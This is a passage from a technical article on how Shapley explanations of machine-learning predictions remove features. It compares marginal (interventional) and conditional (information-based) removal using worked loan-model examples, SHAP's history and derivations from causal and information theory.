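# Removing features in Shapley explanations: causal intervention or loss of information

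## How Shapley explanations work and why features must be removed

A Shapley explanation splits one prediction of a machine-learning model into amounts, one for each of the model's input features. Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants, the average score is 50, and one applicant gets 90. A Shapley explanation of her score assigns part of the 40 extra points to her steady job, part to the house she owns, and so on, so that the amounts for all the features add up to 40. A feature that lowered her score gets a negative amount. The calculation comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 devised a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants.

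The model is a function $f$ that takes $n$ features and returns a number. The input to explain is $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, here the applicant's record, and $X$ is the record of an applicant picked at random from the population. The average prediction is $E[f(X)]$, and the task is to find credits $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$ that add up to $f(x) - E[f(X)]$.

Many sets of credits add up to 40, so we need a rule for choosing one. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, introduce Shapley's rule with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. The value function $v(S)$ gives the profit when exactly the group $S$ is at work. When employee $i$ joins that group, profit changes by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. This change depends on who is already there. For example, two salespeople who cover the same district each add a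 lot of profit if the other is absent, but little if the other is already at work.

Shapley's way out is to average over every possible order of arrival. Line the players up at random, let them in one at a time, and credit each with the change in $v$ at the moment of entry. For player $i$ in the full set $N$ of $n$ players, the average comes to

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

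The fraction looks worse than it is. It is the share of all $n!$ orders in which the members of $S$, and nobody else, come before $i$. With three players, $i$ comes first in a third of the orders, last in another third, and second, with one particular colleague already in, in a sixth. With two players the whole thing shrinks to

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big],$$

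because player 1 arrives first half the time and second half the time.

Shapley proved that no other rule has all four of the following properties, which Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, set out in nearly this form:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.
- Symmetry: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$.
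- Dummy, also known as the null player property: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i = 0$.
- Additivity, here in its slightly stronger linear form: the credits for a combined value function $av + bw$ are $a$ times the credits for $v$ plus $b$ times the credits for $w$.

### From a model to a value function

A machine-learning model is not a game of the kind Shapley studied, as Chen and colleagues point out, so anyone who wants Shapley values for a model must first build a game from it. The features become the players, and a feature is present when the model receives its actual value. The game's function $v$ takes a set of players, but the model $f$ takes a complete list of numbers, and most models cannot run if some entries are blank. The person building the game must therefore choose how to represent absent features to the model. This choice is free, and it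 is called the removal rule.

A toy version of the loan model is $f = 10 + 60x_1 + 20x_2$, where $x_1$ is 1 for applicants with a steady job and $x_2$ is 1 for applicants who own a home. Our applicant has both and scores 90. The simplest removal rule replaces the removed features with values from a fixed record, called a baseline. If the baseline has neither job nor home, the job gets a credit of 60 and the home gets 20. These credits add up to 80 rather than 40 because the applicant's score is now compared with the baseline's score of 10 instead of the average.

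We can't use Shapley's theorem to judge whether that rule was sensible, because its four axioms refer only to $v$ and never to $f$. The theorem gives exactly one set of credits for any value function, but it places no restriction on which value function we choose.

The axioms apply to the value function $v$, so they do not guarantee the same properties relative to the model. Take $f = x_1 + x_2$ with two independent features, each equal to 1 or 2, and suppose that $x_1$ is 2 in 90% of cases and $x_2$ in 50%. The model treats the features alike, but for the input $(2, 2)$, if the absent feature takes its average value, the credits are 0.1 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$. This does not violate the symmetry axiom, because $v$ is not symmetric, since $v(\{1\})$ is 3.5 and $v(\{2\})$ is 3.9. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, discuss the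 general form of this example and find the unequal credits reasonable, because the value further from its average did more to raise the output above the average. Similarly, the dummy axiom does not guarantee zero credit for a feature that the model ignores, since the feature may still change $v$. Researchers disagree about whether such a feature must get zero credit regardless, a requirement called the model dummy property here.

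*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) compares published methods that remove features differently, each presented as "the" Shapley value. Some retrain the model on every subset of the features. Others keep the model and draw absent features from uniform distributions, draw each one independently from its own distribution, condition on the known features, or use a baseline. These methods give features different credits, and sometimes the total credit differs too. One example in the paper is the product $f = x_1 x_2$ of two binary features that are always equal and are 0 or 1 equally often. The average output is 0.5 if the features are drawn together, but 0.25 if they are drawn independently. The output for the input $(1, 1)$ is 1, so the total credit is 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

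In the published abstract, Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that these differences make the uniqueness result "inapplicable". In the preprint (2019), they had written "meaningless". "Inapplicable" is the better word because the theorem holds for each method's own value function but cannot be used to rank the methods.

### Marginal and conditional removal

Two removal rules account for most of the practice. Write $\bar S$ for the features outside $S$, $x_S$ for the known values, and $z$ for a possible set of values of the absent features. Marginal removal uses

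$$v(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] = \sum_z p(z)\, f(x_S, z).$$

Marginal removal keeps the applicant's known entries, fills the blanks with those of an applicant chosen at random regardless of the known entries, and averages the model's output over many such fillings. Each filling takes all the missing entries from one person, so the absent features keep their correlations with each other and lose only their link to the known features. Marginal removal is equivalent to averaging the baseline method over baselines drawn from the data.

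Conditional removal uses

$$v(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big] = \sum_z p(z \mid x_S)\, f(x_S, z).$$

Here the blanks are filled only from applicants who share the known entries. The literature often calls the marginal rule "interventional" and the conditional rule "observational". (For continuous features, integrals replace the sums.)

The formulas differ only in that one uses $p(z)$ and the other uses $p(z \mid x_S)$. If the features are independent, knowing $x_S$ doesn't change the probability of $z$, so both formulas give the same credits. Sundararajan and Najmi state this as a lemma.

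Suppose that the features in the loan model depend on each other, and that 40% of applicants have both a steady job and a home, 40% have neither, 10% have only the job and 10% have only the home. Half of all applicants then own a home, but 80% of those with a steady job do.

| | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| $v$ with nothing known | 50 | 50 |
| $v$ with only the job known | 80 | 86 |
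| $v$ with only the home known | 60 | 78 |
| $v$ with both known | 90 | 90 |
| Credit to the job | 30 | 24 |
| Credit to the home | 10 | 16 |

In the second row, only the job is known, which gives 10 + 60 points for certain, plus 20 times the probability of owning a home. Marginal removal uses the probability for the whole population, 0.5, and gives 80. Conditional removal uses the probability given the job, 0.8, and gives 86. When only home ownership is known, the two methods differ in the same way but by more, because the job has more weight in the model. The two features are correlated, so each carries information about the other, or is a proxy for it. Conditional removal therefore gives home ownership credit for what it reveals about the job.

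Both columns divide the same 40 points, satisfy all four axioms for their own $v$, and are computed correctly. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, treats the two rules as measuring different quantities, so neither is simply a better or worse version of the other. That description seems right, but it leaves open which quantity a person asking for an explanation wants. Some researchers prefer a third rule, causal-graph removal, under which the absent features respond to the known ones according to a causal graph of the world.

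### Setting, observing and information

People who defend marginal removal tend to interpret it causally, as showing what the model's output would be if someone set some of its inputs by hand. This is the intervention reading. Defenders of conditional removal favor the information reading, which is about knowledge and takes removal to show what one could predict if some features were unknown. Each side relies on a few ideas from outside machine learning.

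The causal side draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who introduced a notation to separate seeing from doing. Someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and two clerks each write the result on a card, card A and card B. You read card A and it has "heads" on it. Card B must then have "heads" on it too, so

$$P(B = \text{heads} \mid A = \text{heads}) = 1.$$

Now start again, but this time, without looking, you cross out whatever is on card A and write "heads" yourself. Card B is unaffected. It depends on the toss, and your pen did nothing to the toss. Pearl writes this as

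$$P(B = \text{heads} \mid do(A = \text{heads})) = \tfrac12.$$

The operator $do(\cdot)$ marks an intervention, in which someone sets a variable's value regardless of what normally determines it. The two probabilities differ here because the cards have a common cause. If card B had been copied from card A after your correction, setting card A's value and observing it would have given the same probability.

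The information side starts from entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is:

$$H(A) = -\sum_a p(a) \log_2 p(a).$$

The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and the toss of a coin with heads on both sides has an entropy of 0 because the result is certain. Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces the entropy of another: $I(A;B) = H(B) - H(B \mid A)$, where $H(B \mid A)$ is the average entropy left in $B$ once $A$ is known. The clerks' cards share 1 bit because reading card A removes the 1 bit of uncertainty about card B. Cards that record two separate tosses share 0 bits. The job and the home in the loan example share about 0.28 bits. Mutual information is zero exactly when two variables are independent. With two features, independence is also the condition under which the removal rules must agree for every model.

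### How SHAP came to define one rule and compute the other

Part of the confusion over removal is historical. The most popular software for Shapley explanations is SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations". Its forerunner, a short paper titled *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016), described taking expectations over missing inputs but did not specify the distribution. A year later, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) explicitly defined SHAP values as the Shapley values of a conditional expectation, which amounts to conditional removal.

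But conditional expectations are hard to compute. A few lines after the definition, Lundberg and Lee replace the conditional distribution of the absent features with their marginal distribution, assuming the features are independent. They present this as an optional simplification that earlier methods had also made, but Kernel SHAP, their general-purpose algorithm, came to use it. Users therefore had a definition based on the conditional distribution and values computed from the marginal one, which do not match when features are correlated.

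The 2017 paper also contains a uniqueness theorem, which uses a slightly different list of properties and explicitly applies to a given way of representing missing inputs. Separately, the theorem is flawed because Lundberg and Lee wrongly held that their list made symmetry redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi gave a counterexample in which always crediting the features in one fixed order satisfies every property on the list but does not produce Shapley values.

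For models built from decision trees, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) instead tried to estimate the conditional expectation directly, in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. When the tree branches on a known feature, their algorithm follows the applicant's branch. When it branches on an absent feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training records that went that way. This is fast, but it reproduces conditional removal only in part. The toy loan model can be written as a tree that branches on the job first and the home second. With only the job known, the algorithm uses the 80% ownership rate among people with jobs and returns the conditional value, 86. With only the home known, it has to split on the job before it can use the home, and it returns the marginal value, 60. The job then gets a credit of 33 and the home 7. If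 the tree branches on the home first, its predictions stay the same, but the credits become 21 and 19. Scott Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi by email that the implicit assumption was that the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree".

In May 2019 this tree walk was still the default. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) also offered the option of assuming that features are independent. That November, Janzing and colleagues argued that the marginal quantity, which had been treated as an approximation of the conditional one, was in fact the right one to compute. They warned against trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional quantity more accurately. According to a footnote in their paper, the developers had meanwhile changed the tree software accordingly. Whitehouse and colleagues report that SHAP's original authors later recommended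 the marginal value function for its causal interpretation, and that it dominates recent work. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) notes that the marginal algorithm by then ran by default whenever a user supplied a reference dataset.

In the June 2026 documentation of SHAP, the tree explainer's default removal rule still depends on whether the user passes in background data. The default setting, "auto", applies marginal removal if they do and the 2018 tree walk if they don't. This setting arrived with version 0.47, which SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) date to March 2025; the latest release they list is 0.52.0, of 28 May 2026. Gnasso writes that recent releases default to the marginal rule, which is true only for users who supply the data. Two analysts can therefore explain the same applicant with the same model and default setting, and one will report 30 points for the job while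 the other reports 33 or 21, depending on how the tree branches.

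## Removal as an intervention on the model's inputs

Janzing and colleagues ask why a program's output for one record lies above or below its average output. Their argument that marginal removal is the right rule for answering this question has four premises:

1. An explanation should say how far each input value is responsible for the output, and an input is responsible only if the output depends on it.
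2. The inputs of a program cause its output.
3. The true features of an object are distinct from the values that go into the program, even when the two agree.
4. Setting some inputs by hand leaves the other inputs at their natural joint distribution.

Janzing and colleagues admit that it sounds trivial to say that inputs cause outputs, but they spell it out because causation in the world can run the other way. A disease causes a fever, but in a program that diagnoses the disease, the temperature entered causes the diagnosis. Their argument is only about the program, so $Y$ stands for the program's output, not the patient's actual condition.

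They write $\tilde X_j$ for the applicant's true feature and $X_j$ for the value the program receives. Normally $X_j = \tilde X_j$, because the bank copies the applicant's details correctly. But a clerk could type "steady job" for an applicant who has none. The applicant would still be unemployed, and the rest of the form would stay the same.

### From the premises to marginal removal

The premises define a causal graph with an arrow from each true feature to its own input and from every input to $Y$. The true features may cause one another or share hidden causes in any way.

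Now someone sets the inputs in $S$ to the values $x_S$. This cuts the arrows that run into those inputs from their true features. No arrow leads from one input to another, so the remaining inputs go on copying their own true features and keep the distribution $p(z)$. Hence

$$
\begin{aligned}
E[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] &= \sum_z P\big(X_{\bar S} = z \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big)\, f(x_S, z) \\
&= \sum_z p(z)\, f(x_S, z) \\
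&= E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line averages the program's output over all possible values of the other inputs. The second line holds because the intervention doesn't affect those inputs, which keep their correlations with each other. The result is the value function of marginal removal.

In the loan example, suppose a clerk sets the home field to "yes" in the files of randomly chosen applicants. The average score is 60, the marginal value of knowing only the home field. If the clerk instead selects files that already have "yes" in that field, the average is 78, the conditional value, because more of those applicants have a steady job. The additional 18 points come entirely from the job field. Conditional removal includes them in the value of knowing the home field, which is the mistake Janzing and colleagues want to correct.

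The derivation doesn't require knowing how the features are causally related in the world. The sum is the same whether steady jobs enable people to buy homes or rich parents help their children get both, because entering "yes" in the job field doesn't change whether anyone owns a home. The only causal fact it requires is that the inputs produce the output, which anyone with access to the program can confirm by running it. This is a large practical advantage, since analysts rarely know the causal graph of the features they work with.

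The conclusion covers only the program. In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues describe marginal removal as an intervention on the values in the computer, equivalent to assuming a flat causal graph, one without arrows between features. *FADO* (2026), a paper on learning causal explanations from data, adds that the choice between marginal and conditional removal does not by itself identify the process that generated the data. If a flat graph contained only the features, they would be independent of each other. In the graph of Janzing and colleagues, however, the true features cause the inputs and keep the absent ones correlated.

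### The earlier version: Quantitative Input Influence

Most of this was published before the 2017 SHAP paper. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016), Datta, Sen and Zick proposed a family of measures, called QII, for reports that explain an algorithm's decisions to people. Janzing and colleagues acknowledge that this work contains, at least implicitly, all the ideas in their own paper. It doesn't discuss SHAP's conditional definition, which came later.

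The running example is a moving company whose hiring program receives each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights. The two are correlated with each other and with the hiring decisions. Under US discrimination law, it matters which input the program uses, because the company might defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity. An analyst sees that the program approves 20% of women. She replaces each woman's gender field with a random value, and the number of approvals doesn't change. When she does the same with lifting ability, the program approves more women. She concludes that lifting ability influences the women's results more than gender does.

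Datta and colleagues then tested this on real data. They trained four kinds of classifier to predict income from a census dataset and arrests from a survey of young Americans, once with gender among the inputs and once without. Measures of association barely changed. For logistic regression on the arrest data, the mutual information between gender and the predicted outcome was 0.049 with gender as an input and 0.050 without it, while the QII of gender fell from 0.135 to 0. The definition of QII guarantees a zero for any input the classifier does not receive, so the informative result is the stable association. It means that an auditor who looks only at association can't tell whether a classifier receives gender.

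For sets of inputs, QII measures how much the output changes, on average, when random values replace the inputs in a set $R$. For one person's outcome this is

$$f(x) - E\big[f(x_{\bar R}, X_R)\big] = v(N) - v(N \setminus R),$$

where $v$ is the value function of marginal removal. Datta and colleagues then apply Shapley's formula to this quantity. They start from the complete record and randomize its inputs one after another, while the usual calculation starts from nothing and fills inputs in. In any given order, what a feature takes away when it leaves is what it would have added in the reverse order. Since the formula averages over all orders, both calculations give the same credits. In the loan example, randomizing the job costs 30 points, randomizing the home costs 10, and randomizing both costs 40, so the credits are again 30 and 10.

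The match depends on how QII draws the random values. The 2016 definition explicitly draws the inputs in a set from their joint distribution, as marginal removal does, but later papers often describe it differently. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) reports that QII draws each replaced input separately from its own distribution, and *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) likewise lists QII under the product of the separate distributions. The confusion may come from other passages in which Datta and colleagues call the draws independent, because the draws are independent of the record under study but not necessarily of each other.

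An example from Merrick and Taly shows how the choice between joint and separate draws changes the credits. Of ten applicants to the moving company, five are men who lift well, four are men who don't, and one is a woman who doesn't. The program hires only men who lift well. For one of the men it hires, joint draws give gender a credit of 0.05 and lifting 0.45, while separate draws give 0.075 and 0.475. The totals differ because the credits add up to the difference between his outcome, 1, and the average hiring rate. That rate is 0.5 among the actual applicants, but separate draws imply a rate of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

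### The copied bit

Janzing and colleagues use a very small example to show what goes wrong with conditional removal. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it ignores its second input. Each feature is 0 or 1 equally often, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. For the input $(1, 1)$, the two rules give the following values.

| | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| $v$ with nothing known | 1/2 | 1/2 |
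| $v$ with only $x_1$ known | 1 | 1 |
| $v$ with only $x_2$ known | 1/2 | 1 |
| $v$ with both known | 1 | 1 |
| Credit to $x_1$ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Credit to $x_2$ | 0 | 1/4 |

The value functions differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. Setting $x_2$ to 1 by hand does not affect $x_1$, which is still 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average output stays at 1/2. But observing that $x_2$ is 1 means that $x_1$ must also be 1, and so must the output.

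Conditional removal gives half of the total credit of 1/2 to $x_2$, a feature that cannot change the output. For the input $(0, 0)$, both credits are negative, and $x_2$ gets −1/4. Janzing and colleagues conclude that a nonzero conditional credit does not imply that the model depends on the feature. This follows from the algebra, but it would refute conditional removal only if credit had to track dependence, and some researchers hold that a proxy can deserve credit for other reasons. The marginal column also has a weakness, because computing it requires running the model on $(0, 1)$, an input that never occurs.

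### Linear models and the experiments

For linear models, marginal removal has a simple formula. Take $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_n x_n$ and write $\mu_j$ for the average of feature $j$. Absent features enter the value function only through their averages:

$$v(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j \in S} \beta_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} \beta_j \mu_j.$$

When feature $i$ joins the known features, $\beta_i x_i$ replaces $\beta_i \mu_i$. The change is the same whichever features came before, so averaging over orders makes no difference, and

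$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i).$$

A feature's credit is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. For the loan applicant, this gives 60 × (1 − 0.5) = 30 for the job and 20 × (1 − 0.5) = 10 for the home. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) note in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the formula holds for marginal removal whether or not the features are independent.

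Under conditional removal it does. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out the case of two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and with correlation $\rho$:

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 - \tfrac12\,\rho\,(\beta_1 x_2 - \beta_2 x_1).$$

This assumes that the average of one feature, given the other, is a linear function of the other, which holds for Gaussian features and for pairs of yes-or-no features. The first term is the marginal credit. The second term moves credit between the features, so feature 2's credit changes by the same amount with the opposite sign. In the loan example, the correlation is 0.6. After rescaling the features to mean 0 and variance 1, the coefficients are 30 and 10 and the applicant's values are both 1. The job's credit therefore changes by −0.3 × (30 − 10) = −6, from 30 to 24, and the home's credit rises by 6, from 10 to 16.

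Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, for which they could write down the correct credit in advance. They took it to be $\beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$. In the first experiment, the model had three features, one with a coefficient of zero and two with random coefficients. The features were Gaussian, and both their covariance matrix and the record to explain changed at random from run to run. In each of 1,000 runs, they computed marginal credits with SHAP and conditional credits with shapr, a package for conditional removal, and compared both with the correct credit. A second experiment had ten features, three with coefficients of zero.

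The third experiment used real data, a public collection of 10,299 smartphone sensor records of people doing activities such as walking, each with 561 features. The features depend on each other because a person's activity affects them all. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four features at random and trained a linear model to predict one of them from the other three. The model didn't have to predict well, because they only needed to be able to inspect its coefficients. In all three experiments, the marginal credits were closer to the yardstick than the conditional ones.

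For a linear model, $\beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$ is the marginal Shapley value, as the formula above shows, so the experiments compared marginal removal with itself. The only error left was in estimating the mean. If $m_j$ is the mean in the sample that the software used, the computed credit differs from $\beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$ by $\beta_j(\mu_j - m_j)$. With 1,000 Gaussian records, this error is typically about 3% of the feature's standard deviation, times its coefficient. It is zero when the coefficient is zero, which explains why Janzing and colleagues found the most precise results for the features that the model ignored.

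The errors under conditional removal were just as predictable. For two features, they equal the second term in Rozenfeld's formula, which can be computed without running an experiment. In the sensor data they also include estimation errors, because shapr had to approximate the unknown conditional distributions by giving more weight to records similar to the one under study. The histograms don't separate these estimation errors from the errors due to conditional removal itself.

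The experiments illustrate the argument and show that the two rules give different results on real data, but they can't decide between the rules. A defender of conditional removal could run the same experiments with the conditional formula as the benchmark, and marginal removal would do worse. There is a reason for the benchmark the experiments used. The difference between the output and its average is a sum of terms $\beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, each with one feature in it, so it is natural to call each term that feature's contribution. But 24 and 16 add up to 40 just as 30 and 10 do. Preferring 30 and 10 requires already believing that credit should follow the way the function uses its inputs, which is the premise the experiments were supposed to support.

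### What a critic has to reject

The derivation is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise. None of the critics discussed here denies that a program's inputs cause its output. Some object to how the intervention works, and others to its purpose.

The phrase "natural joint distribution" doesn't specify which population the distribution describes. Merrick and Taly treat Shapley credits as a contrast between one input and a set of reference inputs, which they want analysts to choose to suit their question. Suppose the bank compares our applicant only with other homeowners, whose average score is 78. By the linear formula, her job gets 60 × (1 − 0.8) = 12 points and her home gets none. These credits explain why she scored more than the average homeowner, rather than the average applicant. Datta and colleagues also allow for different reference populations, and suggest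 using a single person's record as the reference when the question is why one person got a different decision from another. The do-derivation works for any of these populations, so this criticism refines marginal removal but doesn't support conditional removal. Conditional removal doesn't fit the scheme because it uses a different population for each set of known features.

Another doubt concerns which inputs the intervention acts on. In a review published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020), a reviewer of a paper on causal Shapley values asked why anyone would intervene on the known features when the aim is to simulate how the model behaves without the absent ones. The same question applies to the formula of Janzing and colleagues, where $do(\cdot)$ sets the known inputs. For marginal removal, QII intervenes on the removed inputs instead, by randomizing them, and produces the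 same credits, so an analyst can use either description of the intervention.

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) agree that removal should involve an intervention, and they grant that the calculation reduces to marginal removal if true features are separated from inputs. They reject that separation because they want explanations to include causal links among the real features. They object that marginal credits capture only direct effects, so a root cause that works through other features, such as a genetic marker, gets no credit for its indirect influence.

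The distinction between a form and the person it describes is hard to fault, and Heskes and colleagues don't dispute it. They disagree about which of the two an explanation should describe, which depends on the first premise, on what an explanation is for. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, describes marginal removal as suitable for causal reasoning under the implicit assumption that the features can be intervened on independently. This is always true of the fields of a form, since a clerk can type anything into any of them, but it may well be false of a person's job and home.

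Rozenfeld tries to show that conditional removal fails even by its own standards. With two features, the conditional credits are the average of two other sets of credits, one appropriate if feature 1 causes feature 2 and the other if feature 2 causes feature 1. He infers that conditional removal mistakes correlation for causation, in both directions at once. The identity is correct, but Shapley's formula with two players always averages over the two orders of arrival. Someone who learns the two features one after the other, in random order, would do the same arithmetic without any belief about causes. The causal interpretation comes from Rozenfeld's further claim that explainability is ultimately about causality, which a critic who rejects the first premise also rejects.

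The real disagreement is over that premise. In their 2020 paper, Chen and colleagues accept it for some purposes and not for others. They say that an explanation can be "true to the model" or "true to the data", and that the choice depends on the application. They also concede that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI, where the goal is to explain the model itself. Covert and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that paper, argue for conditional removal because they consider it the only rule consistent with the standard axioms of probability, and because it lets them interpret explanations in terms of information. They want to measure what each feature reveals about the output, and the intervention leaves this out because a "yes" that a clerk types into a stranger's file reveals nothing about the rest of the file.

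## Removal as a loss of information

The claim that only conditional removal respects the axioms of probability depends on interpreting every prediction as an estimate of the outcome given the features used. Most classifiers learn to estimate the probability of an outcome given all the features, and most regression models learn to estimate its average. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues propose interpreting predictions from fewer features the same way. The two kinds of prediction then describe the same people, so they must be consistent with each other.

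### Why the laws of probability single out one rule

Suppose the loan score is the applicant's percentage chance of repaying. Homeowners with a steady job have a 90% chance, and homeowners without one have a 30% chance. If we don't know whether a homeowner has a steady job, their chance is the average of these two figures, weighted by the share of homeowners who do and don't have one. In the example 80% do, so the chance is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78%. Any other answer would contradict either the two predictions or the employment rate.

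The general argument has the same steps. Write $f(x)$ for the model's probability that the outcome is $y$, and $q$ for a distribution of the features. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
q(y \mid x_S) &= \sum_z q(y, z \mid x_S) \\
&= \sum_z q(y \mid x_S, z)\, q(z \mid x_S) \\
&= \sum_z f(x_S, z)\, q(z \mid x_S).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line adds up the probabilities of $y$ occurring with each possible set of absent values. The second line uses the definition of conditional probability, and the third inserts the model's predictions. The result is conditional removal, with $q$ as the distribution of the data.

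Covert and colleagues call a removal rule consistent with $q$ if its predictions obey these laws. They prove that exactly one rule is consistent with a given $q$ for a classifier, and they extend this to regression models, which predict an average instead of a probability. In the proofs, they also check that removing features in two stages gives the same answer as removing them all at once. A consistent prediction can still be wrong, as the 78% would be if the model were wrong about homeowners without jobs.

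The distribution $q$ need not be the real one, so we can look for a population that fits each of the other rules. The product of marginals, which draws every absent feature separately, is consistent with an imaginary population in which each feature is as common as in reality but no two features are related. In the loan example, half of the applicants in this population would have a job and half would own a home, but only 25% would have both, compared with 40% of the real applicants. Homeowners would be no more likely than anyone else to have a job, and 60% of homeowners would repay. A fixed baseline fits a population in which everyone has the baseline's values.

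Marginal removal keeps the correlations among the absent features, but the values it gives may not match the average outputs in any population. For the product $f = x_1 x_2$ from before, where the two features are always equal, it gives 1/2 when nothing is known, 1/2 when only $x_1 = 1$ is known, and 0 when only $x_1 = 0$ is known. In any population, the first value would have to be a weighted average of the other two, which is possible only if $x_1$ is always 1. By the same reasoning, $x_2$ is always 1, so the average output would be 1, not 1/2.

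Covert and colleagues find that the tree walk from SHAP's 2018 algorithm isn't consistent with any distribution either. For the loan tree that branches on the job first, the walk's values imply that 80% of people with jobs own homes and only 20% of people without jobs do. They also imply that homeowners and non-owners are equally likely to have jobs, which contradicts those percentages.

None of this refutes the intervention reading. Under that reading, the 60 for the home field is a probability under $do(\cdot)$ and need not equal the repayment rate among actual homeowners. The theorem counts against marginal removal only when someone presents its output as a prediction from partial knowledge. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) does this. It describes the value function as the model's average value if only the features in $S$ are known,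 then defines it by the marginal formula, which it calls the most common choice. For someone who knows only that the applicant owns a home, the average score is 78, not the 60 that the marginal formula gives.

A separate argument for conditional removal doesn't involve the outcome. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, show that the conditional average is the guess at the model's full output from $x_S$ alone with the smallest mean squared error. For a homeowner's score, guessing the conditional average of 78 gives a mean squared error of 576, while guessing 60 gives 900. The result holds even for a model that predicts repayment badly, because we are guessing the model's output.

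### From loss to mutual information

So far $v(S)$ has been a prediction. To get from predictions to information, we need to measure how good a prediction is. The usual measure for classifiers is cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred. The loss is 0 bits if that probability was 100%, 1 bit if it was 50%, and 2 bits if it was 25%. Now let $v(S)$ be minus the average loss over the whole population when the model is given only the features in $S$, so that higher values mean better predictions.

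The first step is to find the best possible model. For a record $x$, the expected loss is

$$\sum_y p(y \mid x) \log_2 \frac{1}{f(y \mid x)} = H(Y \mid x) + D\big(p(Y \mid x) \,\|\, f(Y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $H(Y \mid x)$ is the entropy of the outcome for people with that record, and no model can reduce it. The term $D(p \,\|\, f) = \sum_y p(y) \log_2 \frac{p(y)}{f(y)}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities $f$ are from the true probabilities $p$. It is never negative and is zero only if $f$ and $p$ are the same. The optimal model therefore outputs the true probabilities, $f(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$.

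Next, remove the features outside $S$ by conditional removal. The prediction becomes

$$\sum_z p(z \mid x_S)\, p(y \mid x_S, z) = p(y \mid x_S),$$

which is the best possible prediction from $x_S$. Its average loss is $E[-\log_2 p(Y \mid X_S)]$, and this is the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X_S)$. Hence

$$v(S) = -H(Y \mid X_S) = I(Y; X_S) - H(Y).$$

The value of a set of features is the mutual information between those features and the outcome, minus a constant. The constant cancels whenever we subtract one value from another, so it doesn't affect the credits. When feature $i$ joins the known features, the value rises by the conditional mutual information

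$$I(Y; X_i \mid X_S) = H(Y \mid X_S) - H(Y \mid X_S, X_i),$$

which is the amount that feature $i$ tells us about the outcome when we already know $X_S$. It is never negative, and Shapley's formula averages it over the possible orders.

For example, let $A$ and $B$ be the results of two independent tosses of a fair coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Let $Y = A \text{ AND } B$, so that $Y$ is 1 only if both are heads.

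| Known | Entropy left in $Y$ (bits) | Information about $Y$ (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.811 | 0 |
| $A$ only | 0.5 | 0.311 |
| $B$ only | 0.5 | 0.311 |
| Both | 0 | 0.811 |

In the first row, $Y$ is 1 with probability 1/4. When $A$ is known, it is 0 half the time, which settles $Y$, and 1 the other half, which leaves $Y$ as uncertain as a fair toss. The average is half a bit. A feature therefore contributes 0.311 bits if we learn it first and 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits if we learn it second, so each gets a credit of

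$$\tfrac12 \times 0.311 + \tfrac12 \times 0.5 = 0.406.$$

The two credits add up to the full 0.811 bits. Each feature's credit of 0.406 bits is the average of what it adds when the other feature is absent and what it adds when the other is present, and it equals neither amount. Some critics consider this averaging a weakness.

### Which explanations come in bits

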